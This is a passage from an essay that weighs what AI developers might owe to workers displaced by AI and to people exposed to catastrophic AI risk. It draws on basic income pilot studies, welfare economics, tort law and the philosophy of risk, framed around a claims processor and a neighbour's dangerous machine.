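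Even the fall in employment may not be typical of cash programmes. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 pilots paid at least 500 people, and the OpenResearch result deserves more weight than one from a small pilot.

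### Research on people who lose work to AI

The AI Dividend, which began paying workers $1,000 a month in March 2026, does choose people because they have lost pay or opportunities to AI. By May it had nearly 50 participants. In part of a report by the journalist Brian Merchant, reposted by the forum user porcoesphino, one of the organisers says the programme is meant for call centre workers, copywriters, journalists and data annotators as well as tech workers. But many of the first recipients were software engineers, some of whom had been looking for a job for over a year. Payments run into 2027, so it is too early for results.

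The pilot's results, when they come, will be hard to interpret. The organisers assess applicants as they apply rather than selecting them at random. If 30 of the 50 participants find work within a year, some would have found it anyway, and without a comparison group researchers can't tell how many. Moneywise reports that the programme combines the cash with training, which makes their effects difficult to separate. The pilot is also so small that an employment effect as large as OpenResearch's would amount to two people. It can still help its participants, and researchers could use their accounts of what the money did for them to decide what to measure in a larger trial.

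Anthropic's $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund could pay for a longer trial of unconditional income. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) covers five areas: how companies introduce AI, retraining, income support, workers' stakes in AI-driven growth, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million. The projects it wants to support include longer trials of unconditional income "at livable levels", designed for a future in which many people go without paid work for a long time. Researchers would study family stability, child development and how people organise their days, as well as work and spending.

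If a livable level meant $2,500 a month, paying 1,000 people for five years in such a trial would cost $150 million. A $30 million grant would pay for 200 people, with nothing left for a control group or the researchers, though Anthropic says it can give more for exceptional proposals. It also suggests community pilots in which data centres or companies that use AI would pay a return to local residents. These might show what happens to rents and jobs when most people in a town receive money, which the OpenResearch study could not. None of the five areas covers payment for living with a risk of catastrophe.

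### Why a cash trial could measure one claim and not the other

A trial with displaced workers could show how much of their lost income a monthly payment replaces. Researchers could estimate the loss by comparing the later pay of people like the claims processor with that of similar people who kept their jobs, then give the payment to a randomly chosen group of the displaced workers. The claims processor's pay fell by $1,300 a month when she lost her old job. If she responded as the OpenResearch participants did, she would earn 16 cents less for each dollar she received. With $1,000 a month from the fund, she would earn $160 less in the shop, which would leave her $460 short instead of $300. But she would also have a few more free hours, which are worth something to her, so $460 overstates her remaining loss.

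We cannot learn from the trial whether anyone owed a recipient the $1,000. OpenAI's money was a gift, and it would have covered the same rent if a court had ordered OpenAI to pay it. People might react differently to money they believe they are owed, and a trial could test that by telling two groups different things about the same payment. That trial would still measure only the effect of the belief, which could be mistaken.

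For the claim about catastrophic risk, this kind of study cannot measure even the loss. OpenResearch could hand out money by lottery, but everyone in the study lived with the same risk from AI, so any effect the risk had on both groups cancels out when researchers compare them. Researchers also could not expose only half of the participants, because a catastrophe that could kill everyone would threaten the control group too.

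Exposure to a danger may also have no measurable effect if the harm never comes. Suppose someone points a gun at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger, with a one in a thousand chance that it will fire. It doesn't, and the gunman leaves $1,000 on the bedside table. A researcher who visits a year later can interview the man only because he survived. She finds him in good health, perhaps with less credit card debt. She would find the same thing whether a fair payment for the danger was $10 or $1 million, or whether no amount of money could have made it acceptable.

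She could tell the man what happened and ask whether he thinks $1,000 is enough. His answer would matter, but it would be a judgement about the shooting, and we couldn't infer it from the improvement in his finances. Similarly, people who receive an AI company's money might say they worry less about AI, even though the danger hasn't changed. To know whether the money had compensated them for that danger, we would need to know how large the risk is, how much money would make up for it, and whether money can make up for it at all when nobody asked them first. If someone could answer those questions, a cash trial would help show how much better off a given payment makes people.

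## What is owed to people who lose work to AI

The claims processor can show that she lost $1,300 a month, but that doesn't establish that anyone owes her the money. People often lose income because of other people's decisions, and usually nobody has to compensate them. Her employer, an insurer, found a cheaper way to handle claims, and an AI developer sold it the software. Most lawyers and economists would say that neither owes her anything beyond whatever notice or severance the law and her contract provide. There are several arguments that more is owed, but they differ on who should pay, how much, and whether the money should go to her or to everybody.

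### Loss without legal injury

In 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school in their town. The competition had forced them to cut their fees from as much as 40 pence a pupil each quarter to 12. The judges awarded them nothing because they had no right to keep their pupils, so the newcomer had not taken anything that was theirs. Lawyers call this *damnum absque injuria*, or loss without legal injury. The result might have been different if the rival had spread lies about them or frightened the children away.

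The claims processor had a right to her wages for the work she did, but most American employees have no right to keep their jobs. She was also free to leave, and if she had left for a better job, she would not have owed the insurer the cost of finding a replacement.

Economists usually reach the same result through the concept of a pecuniary externality, which is a loss that reaches people only through prices. Suppose a laundry washes 100 shirts a week at $5 each, and a rival opens across the street and charges $4. The first laundry has to match the price, so it loses $100 a week, but its customers save $100. If soot from a factory had ruined $100 worth of shirts, nobody would have gained anything, so economists would generally charge the factory but not the rival laundry. Wages are prices too. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) accept that replacing labour "is not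 itself an externality", although they think that doing it on a large scale could harm others, for example by reducing payroll tax revenue.

The $100 loss and the $100 gain cancel out in money, but an essay on the economics site Econlib objects that we have no reason to suppose one person's gain exactly offsets another's loss. If the owner of the first laundry is poor and her customers are rich, the loss probably matters more. That is a good reason to redistribute some income to her, but it doesn't show that the rival wronged her.

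### The winners could pay

Suppose the insurer used to pay the claims processor $4,000 a month and now pays $1,200 a month for the AI system that does the same work. The insurer saves $2,800 a month, and she loses $1,300. The insurer could pay her the whole $1,300 and still be $1,500 better off.

The change therefore passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the British economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. As The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains, a change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. He considered it "a political question" whether the landowners should get any money.

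One argument that displaced workers are owed compensation starts from the defense that AI could make everybody better off. That outcome requires paying the workers who lose their jobs. If they aren't paid, some people gain, but a claims processor replaced by AI is worse off. The argument concludes that people who justify their gains by the possibility of compensation should provide it.

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, had some sympathy with this. He wrote that economic progress had left behind "a roll of victims" because reformers had usually not compensated the people they hurt. But he did not think losers should always get compensation, and he was especially doubtful when inventions caused the loss. In a footnote, he described the "hard-boiled" view that people ought to have allowed for such risks, and said that for inventions this is "probably a decisive consideration".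 That view seems too harsh on someone who learned to process claims in 2010, when it would have been hard to foresee that software would do the whole job. It is more convincing for someone who entered the occupation last year.

The test also has a logical flaw, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. A move from one situation to another and the move back can both pass, which would make each situation better than the other. Suppose that in the first situation Adam has two loaves and Eve has one bottle of milk, and in the second Adam has one loaf and Eve has two bottles. Both would rather have a loaf and a bottle than two of the same thing. If we move from the first situation to the second, Eve can give Adam a bottle. He then has a loaf and a bottle, which he prefers to two loaves, and she has one bottle, as before, so the move passes. If we move back, Adam can give Eve a loaf. He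 still has one loaf, and she has a loaf and a bottle, which she prefers to two bottles, so the move back passes too.

According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, this kind of contradiction doesn't arise if relative prices stay the same. Relative prices would hardly change when one insurer replaces one employee. But AI could change wages and prices throughout the economy, and then it is much less clear what it means to say that the winners could compensate the losers.

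In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz distinguish innovators' profits from the gains and losses that arise because AI changes wages and other prices. For example, a landowner near a data centre may collect more rent without having invented anything. The government can tax some of that windfall without discouraging invention, and Korinek and Stiglitz argue that under plausible conditions this could raise enough to compensate the workers who lose. If the government can't or won't pay this compensation, those workers have a good reason to oppose the technology.

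On this view, everyone who gained owes the debt, including the insurer's shareholders and customers as well as the AI developer. The claims processor could not realistically collect from each of them, so the state would have to collect the money and pay her, as the US did for workers who lost their jobs to imports under its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme. Her neighbour who kept her job would get nothing. Hicks warns that the taxes needed for compensation may themselves reduce production, so we should judge the change and the payment together.

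### Lost customers

Workers who lose their wages spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that layoffs therefore cost other companies money, and that this leads each company to replace more workers than is good for companies as a group.

In the paper's model, several identical companies decide how many tasks to automate, and each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last. Suppose there are five companies and the claims processor spends half her income on what they sell. When her income falls by $1,300, the five companies together lose $650 in sales. Her employer loses only a fifth of that, $130, and the other four lose $520. If a harder task would save a company only $400 by replacing someone like her, the company still automates it because $400 is more than $130, even though the five companies together lose $250. All five face the same choice,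 so they can all end up with lower profits than if they had held back. With the paper's illustrative figures and a large number of competitors, companies automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

Companies can't solve this by agreeing to automate less, because each would make more money by breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated task by the amount that other companies lose, which is $520 in this example. The company would then keep the worker on the harder task. But the insurer saves $2,800 by replacing the claims processor, so it would pay the tax and still lay her off.

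Treating the tax as a debt to the worker who lost her job is odd, since the cost that the insurer ignores falls on its competitors. The tax would be justified even if the government cared only about profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer to spend the revenue on wage insurance or retraining for displaced workers, which would also restore some of the lost sales. That is a sensible use of the money, but it does not mean that the companies owe it to the workers.

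One could also object that this is a pecuniary externality. In the basic model, the companies produce a fixed amount and the price falls until people buy all of it, so buyers gain from the lower prices that hurt competitors. The argument is stronger if weak demand leaves people and machines idle. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model such an economy in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, AI shifts income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners of capital, who save more. Companies then sell less and invest less, and output falls even though each worker can produce more.

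However, Fornaro and Wolf also find that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates enough to keep everyone employed. This may be difficult, because the policy raises inflation at first, and later interest rates may already be at zero. They suggest adding employment subsidies or cuts to taxes on labour. If these policies work, the lost-demand argument largely fails, although the claims processor may still be earning $2,700 in a shop.

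### What everybody contributed

The AI Pledge for Humanity justifies the income it proposes by the work and public research that went into AI, not by what AI does to jobs, and says this income "isn't charity."

One difficulty is that we learn from other people's work all the time without paying for it. A novelist who has read a thousand library books doesn't owe their authors a share of her royalties. People's contributions to AI are also very unequal. If the payment is for those contributions, it is strange to give the same amount to a journalist who has published millions of words and a nurse who has published none.

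The petition's answer is that the income is an inheritance rather than a wage. Siblings can inherit equal shares of a house even if one of them did all the repairs, and nobody alive can claim to have made the language or the mathematics that AI depends on. This is a reasonable case for equal shares, but it also applies to the gains from the printing press and the computer, which relied on common knowledge too. Some people would accept that conclusion, but it makes the payment look less like a debt that AI companies in particular owe and more like an application of a general principle for taxing wealth.

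The claims processor may have contributed more than most people if the insurer's system learned from her old case files, but so may colleagues who still work there. They would all have the same claim to compensation even if AI had never replaced anyone.

### Insurance that nobody sold

Hicks's hard-boiled critic thinks people should have allowed for the risk of an invention. The natural way to allow for a rare, large loss, such as a fire, is to insure against it. But no company sold the claims processor a policy that would pay out if software took over her occupation. An insurer would have had to worry that only people who expected to lose their jobs would buy the policy, and that thousands of them would claim in the same year.

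We can ask how much insurance people would have bought against losing work to AI, if they could. Suppose 100 workers know that AI will replace ten of them and cost each of those ten $1,300 a month, but they don't know which ten. If each of the 100 pays $130 a month, they raise $13,000, enough to cover the ten losses in full. Many workers would probably agree to such a plan, though perhaps with less than full cover, because people guaranteed their whole old salary have less reason to look for a better job. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used imaginary insurance of this kind in *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981) to work out what a society owes to people with disabilities or low earning power.

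The claims processor never paid the $130, so she cannot claim that anyone broke a contract. Dworkin himself argued against the philosopher John Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. But the imaginary policy can help us decide how to share a risk fairly when the market offered no way to do so. The state would then owe her the payout, since only the state could have made everyone join. The AI developer would owe only its ordinary share of the taxes. I think a fair scheme would have to leave her with less than $1,300, because she would have been paying premiums like everyone else.

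### People who cannot earn a living

The simplest argument for payments is that people need money to live. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) considers a future in which AI and robots can do so much that many people have no way to earn a decent living. A person in that position needs help whether she lost her job to AI, never had one, or spent her savings unwisely.

Some people worry that a claim based on need would be fragile. Governments may have expanded education and welfare partly because they and employers needed healthy, skilled workers, and because those workers could strike. If nobody needs their labour, workers lose that leverage and may lose the payments too. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work the market hardly values, above all the elderly. But they see why people might want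 a firmer guarantee, such as shares of their own, which would keep paying dividends even if a company moved abroad. As an extreme case, they imagine giving citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines, much as strikers can withhold their labour.

Payments based on need would give the claims processor very little at present, because her earnings of $2,700 a month are probably too high to qualify for most help. If she had lost the same $1,300 from a salary of $10,000 a month, hardly anyone would call her needy.

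### How much a lost job costs

The claims processor's loss of $1,300 a month may shrink as she finds better work, or it may last until she retires. Economists have studied how long such losses last mostly by looking at mass layoffs, because when a company dismisses a single employee, that person might have earned less anyway.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer and then lost their jobs when that employer got into trouble. In the long term, these workers lost an average of 25% of their previous earnings per year. For the claims processor, who used to earn $48,000, that would be $12,000 a year.

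In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) added up the losses over 20 years, giving less weight to later years. Men with at least three years in their old job lost an average of 1.4 years' pay if they were laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8%. On the claims processor's old salary, that would be $67,200 or $134,400. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) found that earnings losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times as large as in Denmark and Sweden.

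None of these workers lost their jobs to AI as it exists now, and the losses from AI could be worse. A steelworker whose mill closes can look for another mill. If AI processes claims everywhere, no insurer needs the claims processor's experience. If her pay stayed $1,300 a month lower for 20 years, she would lose about $194,000, or four years of her old salary, with future years discounted at 5%. A payment based on the average would fall far short of that.

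### Who has lost work so far

Some companies have openly replaced many workers with AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas). But the totals are still modest. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers typically lay off more than a million people a month. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI when it was the reason.

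The evidence about young people is mixed. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment there has not noticeably dropped. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects.

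If AI caused the Stanford result, basing payments on lost wages is a problem. A 23-year-old who never got her first job has no old salary to compare with a new one, so wage insurance would give her nothing. Yet she may lose more over her lifetime than the claims processor.

### What a payment to everybody would settle

If every adult received $1,000 a month, the 23-year-old would be included, and nobody would have to prove that AI caused a layoff. How appropriate the payment is depends on why it is owed.

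| Why pay? | Who owes it? | To whom? | What sets the amount? | How does $1,000 a month for everyone fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winners could pay | Everyone who gained, through taxes | People who lost income | Their losses | Leaves the claims processor $300 a month short and pays people who lost nothing |
| Lost demand | Companies that automate | Their competitors, or the state in their place | Sales that competitors lose | Does not change the incentive to automate |
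| Shared contribution | Whoever profits from AI | Everyone | A share of the gains | Fits, if equal shares are fair |
| Missing insurance | The state, using everyone's premiums | People who lost income | The cover they would have bought | Pays too little for large losses and too much for small ones |
| Need | The state | Anyone without enough to live on | What they lack | Helps everyone in need, but also pays the rich |

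Lost demand is the least intuitive case, because an extra $1,000 would let people buy more without reducing the sales lost to each layoff. The claims processor would get the $1,000 whether or not the insurer kept her, so laying her off would still cut her income by $1,300 and other companies' sales by $520. Wage insurance that paid her $1,300 only after a layoff would remove that loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income could make the problem slightly worse, because higher sales attract new companies and each company then bears a smaller share of the damage from its own layoffs. They caution that this result doesn't apply to every design of basic income.

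A universal payment is also a very expensive way to compensate people for lost wages. Paying 250 million adults $1,000 a month costs $3 trillion a year. If a million workers had each lost as much as the claims processor, replacing all their lost pay would cost $15.6 billion.

How long the payments last matters more to the claims processor than whether everyone else gets them. One year of payments comes to $12,000, less than a fifth of the $67,200 loss that Davis and von Wachter's lower estimate implies for her. Twenty years of payments would be worth about $150,000 at the same 5% discount rate, more than even the higher estimate.

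But the larger sum may not count as repayment for the claims processor's lost wages, because her neighbour, who kept her own job, would receive the same $150,000. If that money is each woman's share of what everybody contributed to AI, nobody has paid the claims processor anything for losing her job.

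## What is owed to people exposed to a catastrophic risk

The claims processor can show what she lost with her job, but she has no comparable loss to support her claim about catastrophic risk, because the catastrophe has not happened and may never happen.

Suppose a woman's neighbour keeps a machine in his barn, at the edge of a town of 5,000 people. Running it for a year will earn him $10 million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will explode and kill everyone in town, including him. He runs it for the year without asking anybody. It doesn't explode, and he makes his $10 million. When she finds out, she wants to know what he owes her.

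If she sued him in an American court, she would probably lose. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) quote many scholars who treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the branch of law that makes people pay for injuring others. The Supreme Court applied this requirement in 1997 to Michael Buckley, a pipefitter who had worked around asbestos in New York's Grand Central Terminal for about an hour a day over three years. He was not ill, but his experts put his added risk of dying at between 1% and 5%, at least as high as the risk from the machine. The Court ruled that he could not collect damages for his fear of cancer unless he developed symptoms. It also refused him a lump sum for medical check-ups.

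Courts have practical reasons for this rule, since almost everyone has been near something dangerous at some time. Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour owes the residents anything morally.

### Whether danger is itself a harm

Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm. A rational person would rather not be in danger and would give something up to avoid it. How well off she is depends partly on whether she gets what she reasonably wants, so someone who puts her in danger leaves her worse off and therefore harms her. On this view, the neighbour harmed all 5,000 residents when he switched the machine on, and an explosion would have been a second, much larger harm.

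Thomson had already rejected a similar argument in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). Most people would choose a bruise over a small chance of death, and a bruise is a harm, but it doesn't follow that the small chance of death is one too. She imagines playing Russian roulette on a man called Smith, who never finds out, and the chamber is empty. She sees no reason to say she harmed him. Zhou says in *Undesirably risky affairs* that most writers agree with Thomson, but defends the minority view that an unwanted risk can harm a person.

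The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who is not the co-author of *Negligence Without Harm*, sides with the majority for a more technical reason. "A 1 in 100 chance" can mean that one out of every hundred machines like this one explodes, which makes no difference to people who live beside one of the other ninety-nine. It can also describe how little we know. An engineer who had inspected every bolt might have been able to tell that this machine would hold, in which case the residents were never going to be hurt. The argument is weaker if the explosion depends on something truly random, such as the decay of an atom, because then no inspection could have settled the matter. But Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, also favours a test on which harming someone means making her worse off than she was before, and the residents are as healthy at the end of the year as they were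 at the start.

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argues that imposing a risk on people sets back their interest in autonomy, because it removes some of the acceptable options they need to run their own lives. This is so even if the risk never harms them physically or financially. If someone lays traps in a wood, a walker has fewer safe paths, even if she takes a clear one and never learns about the traps. The account fits the machine better than most risks, because the neighbour left the residents with nowhere safe in town, whereas a drunk driver makes one road unsafe for a few minutes. The residents could have moved away for the year if they had known, but nobody can move away from an AI catastrophe that might kill everyone on Earth.

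One objection to Oberdiek's work, from a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, is that he does not show how a risk the victim never notices reduces her autonomy. Rowe makes a similar complaint in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, using the example of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. A risk must interfere with the victim's interests to be a harm, and Rowe argues that a probability alone can't do so. A trap can interfere with them because it is a physical thing that will close on a foot. But if a machine near someone's home was never going to explode, staying at home was safe all along.

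Residents who know about the machine and lie awake worrying do suffer a harm. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) distinguishes the claim that risk has harmful consequences like this one from the claim that risk is itself a loss of well-being. Anxiety is a poor basis for a claim to compensation for risk, though, because a nervous resident would get more than a calm one and a baby would get nothing. The neighbour could also reduce what he owes by keeping the machine secret, or by handing out tranquillisers, a possibility that Robert Nozick raises in a footnote.

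### Doing wrong without doing harm

A person can do wrong without harming anyone. Thomson thinks it was wrong to play Russian roulette on Smith simply because it imposed a high risk on him and nothing justified it. But she doesn't think it infringed any claim of his, and she treats the duty to compensate someone as arising from the infringement of that person's rights. If she is right, the neighbour should not have run the machine, but his running it doesn't give the residents a claim to payment.

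Thomson argues that people have no right against risk because such a right would be absurdly broad. If a man throws a log onto a public road, he creates a tiny risk for a person in Hong Kong who might unexpectedly fly home, walk along the road and trip. A right against only high risks would be narrower, but Thomson asks how high the risk would have to be. She also points out that there is no single harm to measure, because someone who trips over a log might get a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck. These difficulties hardly arise for the machine, which threatens a known group of people with one harm, death, at a known probability. AI falls between the log and the machine. The people in danger are easy to identify because everyone is at risk, but the possible catastrophes range from a pandemic to a permanent loss of human control, and nobody knows how likely any of them is.

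McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, even small ones. Such a right seems to forbid driving to work, since driving puts other people at a small risk. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates no right, and the other is to accept that people may sometimes infringe a right if they compensate its holder. McCarthy takes the second. For example, a man who will die without a little of his friend's medicine may take it while she is away, but he then has to compensate her. He would owe her nothing if the medicine had never been hers, so he must have infringed her right to it even though he did nothing wrong.

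McCarthy measures the seriousness of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of a harm of 100 units is as serious as a certain harm of one unit. The more serious the risk, the more good must come of it for it to be permissible, and some risks are so grave that no amount of good is enough. A Sunday drive that gives somebody a 1 in a million chance of death needs little justification, but the machine needs a great deal, and its only known benefit so far is that it makes one man rich.

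McCarthy also considers risks that look small because many people share them. In his example, Smith can get rid of a poisonous chemical by dumping it in a pond, which gives his neighbour Bloggs a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or by pouring it into a river, which gives each of a million people a 1 in a million chance. McCarthy thinks that if the pond is wrong, the river is wrong too. Each person downstream faces only a tenth of the risk that Bloggs would, but on average one of them will die. So an AI developer would not have much of a defence if it showed that its latest model adds very little to any one person's chance of being killed.

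McCarthy argues that the right to compensation doesn't require drivers to pay everyone they pass, because there are two ways to compensate a person for a risk. Suppose she faces a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100. The person who imposed the risk can give her $10 now or promise her $100 if she loses the money. If he is certain to keep the promise, she is no worse off either way. McCarthy prefers the promise for most risks. A driver then pays only in the rare cases when he hits someone, it is easy to tell whom he hit, and nobody has to work out how likely the accident was.

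The neighbour's promise would be worthless, because if the machine explodes, he and everyone he owes will be dead. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend McCarthy's theory but recognise that some harms, such as death, can't be compensated afterwards. Payment for those harms has to come in advance, so on this theory the residents have a claim to money even if nobody gets hurt. The amount depends on the probability of an explosion, and for AI, experts disagree about the probability of a catastrophe.

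### When Nozick would allow the machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a boundary around each person that marks what others may not do to her without her consent. He asks why we should ever forbid people to cross it if they pay full compensation afterwards. One of his answers is that people would be afraid even if they expected to be compensated. Someone who reads that a man broke his arm and collected $2,000 might think he was lucky. But if a stranger told her, "I may break your arm next month, and will pay you $2,000 if I do," she would spend the month afraid. Even if the stranger paid the people he attacked, nobody would compensate the others who had been afraid. Not every boundary crossing causes this fear. Most people would not spend a month in terror because somebody might borrow their car and compensate them for it.

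Another answer concerns who gets the profit. Suppose someone would let the neighbour store equipment in her field for as little as $1,000, and he would pay up to $5,000. If he may use the field without asking and compensate her afterwards, he pays $1,000 and keeps the whole $4,000 gain. If he has to ask first, she can bargain for some of it. Nozick calls the price they would have agreed on "market compensation". He adds that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and that a person who crosses a boundary may owe more than he has.

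Nozick does not want to forbid every boundary crossing that lacks consent, because finding the people affected is sometimes impossible, or so expensive that a very useful act would never happen. For acts that only risk crossing a boundary, he lists three possible rules. We can forbid the act and punish it even if nothing goes wrong. We can allow it if whoever does it pays anyone they injure. Or we can allow it if they pay everyone they put at risk, injured or not.

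Suppose the neighbour wants to cut down a dead tree, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will land on the claims processor's empty shed, which would cost $3,000 to replace. The second rule works well for a risk this minor, because money can replace the shed, the neighbour has $3,000, and both of them will be alive to settle the debt. Under the third rule, he would owe her $30 in advance, and she could reasonably find it more trouble than it is worth.

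None of this is true of the machine. People would fear it if they knew about it, and the second rule would never require him to pay anybody, because an explosion would leave no one to collect. Nozick suggests that if death cannot be compensated, the next best thing might be to pay everyone who runs the risk. People could pool these payments and give the money to those who are harmed. This could work for risks that kill a few people and leave thousands of contributors alive to support the victims' families, but it does not help a town where either everyone survives or everyone dies.

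The third rule is still available, but the neighbour may not be able to afford it. Even if he gave away his entire $10 million, each resident would get only $2,000 for accepting a 1 in 100 chance of death. Most people would turn that down. If he can't offer enough for the residents to accept, the money he makes isn't worth the danger to them, and the first rule, which forbids the machine, looks right.

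Nozick also holds that people who forbid a risky activity must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who may not drive although nearly everyone else can. This principle doesn't protect someone who wants to play Russian roulette on other people, and it probably wouldn't require the town to compensate the owner of its only exploding machine if it stopped him. Similarly, an AI company that had to delay a model would lose money, but it wouldn't lose the freedom to do something that ordinary people are free to do.

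Fear is the least reliable part of Nozick's case. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) quotes the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard's complaint that once we may use force against people for "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". The residents might be just as frightened of a harmless radio mast. But even without appealing to fear, we would have good grounds to stop the machine, since the neighbour cannot compensate the people it might kill.

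The case changes if ten people each have a machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the town. Together the machines are about as dangerous as the original one. Each owner can say his machine adds too little risk to frighten anyone, and Nozick thinks it would be too strict to ban all ten if a few would be safe enough. But somebody has to decide which ones may run, and Nozick has no formula for this. He also admits he cannot find a principled line between risks that violate rights and risks that don't. Several companies build advanced AI, so governments face both problems.

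The neighbour has a better defence if a man across the river has a worse machine, with a 1 in 50 chance of destroying the town, and will run it unless the neighbour gets to the customers first. The neighbour can then say he has halved the danger. The residents are better off than if he had done nothing, so by Nozick's standard of full compensation he appears to owe them nothing. Some AI developers defend their work this way, arguing that careful companies should lead because otherwise careless ones will.

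The man across the river may say the same about somebody further upstream. If each owner compares himself with the next, together they can expose the town to great danger and none of them will owe anything. Nozick writes that he "shamelessly" ignores general problems about what would otherwise have happened. One solution here is to compare the residents' position with what it would be if nobody ran a machine. The owners would then owe the residents something as a group, though an owner who actually made the town safer should perhaps pay a smaller share.

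### Risks that people exchange

People often put each other in danger without paying. Nozick reports the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that we think of this as a trade. Each person may impose normal risks of death on others while pursuing her own ends, and in return she lets them do the same to her. A nurse who drives to work endangers a plumber, who endangers her when he drives to his next job. If they had to pay each other, the payments would mostly cancel out, and they would require a great deal of paperwork. Nozick notes that the trade is unfair to children who die before they can impose any risks.

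The legal scholar George Fletcher used a similar idea to explain when people should pay for accidents. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued that a victim has a right to compensation if the person who injured her exposed her to a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks she imposed on him. Two pilots whose planes collide in the air have put each other in similar danger, but a pilot who crashes into a farmhouse has endangered the farmer in a way the farmer never endangered him. Although Fletcher was writing about injuries that had already happened, his test also helps explain why we don't expect payment for the risks of ordinary driving.

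The neighbour fails the test because no one else who lives in the town could destroy it. The risk is not made reciprocal by the fact that he shares the danger. A driver who takes a bend too fast with a stranger in the back seat also risks his own life, but the stranger still has a complaint. If the man across the river also has a machine, the two owners are like the pilots and may owe each other nothing, but both still owe the town.

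Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI models, so their position is close to the neighbour's. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug dose does not expose the company's engineers to anything like the danger they may be creating for her. Many everyday technologies are also dangerous and someone has to develop them, as the companies might point out, but a new bridge does not put everyone on Earth at risk.

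In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to danger by others. He allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. That person doesn't have to impose matching risks on others. Someone who never drives, for example, can still benefit from ambulances and delivery vans. This standard is more promising for AI companies than one that requires matching risks, because people who will never train a model may gain a great deal from one.

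Suppose a disease is going to kill 200 of the 5,000 residents, nobody knows which, and the neighbour's machine makes a cure. Running the machine replaces each resident's 4% chance of dying from the disease with a 1% chance of dying in an explosion. Each resident has a good reason to want it running, and many critics of AI developers would have a good reason to want AI if they thought it offered odds like these. However, the disease would leave 4,800 people to bring up the children and keep the school open, while an explosion would kill everyone. Anyone who thinks the end of the town would be worse than 5,000 separate deaths will want much better odds.

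Even with the cure, the arrangement has to be fair. If the neighbour sold it only to the ten richest families, the others would face the explosion and still have the disease. Payments that spread the gains from AI more widely could help meet this part of Hansson's standard, and some philosophers have argued that everybody who shares the danger should share the benefits. But his standard also covers the system of risk-taking. A resident with a free supply of the cure could still object if the neighbour had left out a cheap safety valve.

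At present, frontier AI does not clearly meet Hansson's conditions. Its benefits are real but do not reach everyone, and the claims processor has so far lost $1,300 a month. The public also has little say in how much danger the companies are allowed to create, though both this and the spread of benefits could change.

### Stopping, precautions, consent and money

The neighbour might owe it to the residents to stop the machine, make it safer, ask their permission, or pay them. On one view, payment comes last. If the machine's only benefit is profit, he should turn it off, and offering each resident $2,000 does not make it acceptable to leave it on. Similarly, a judge may order a property owner to end a serious danger before anyone is hurt, even though the people next door could not yet collect damages.

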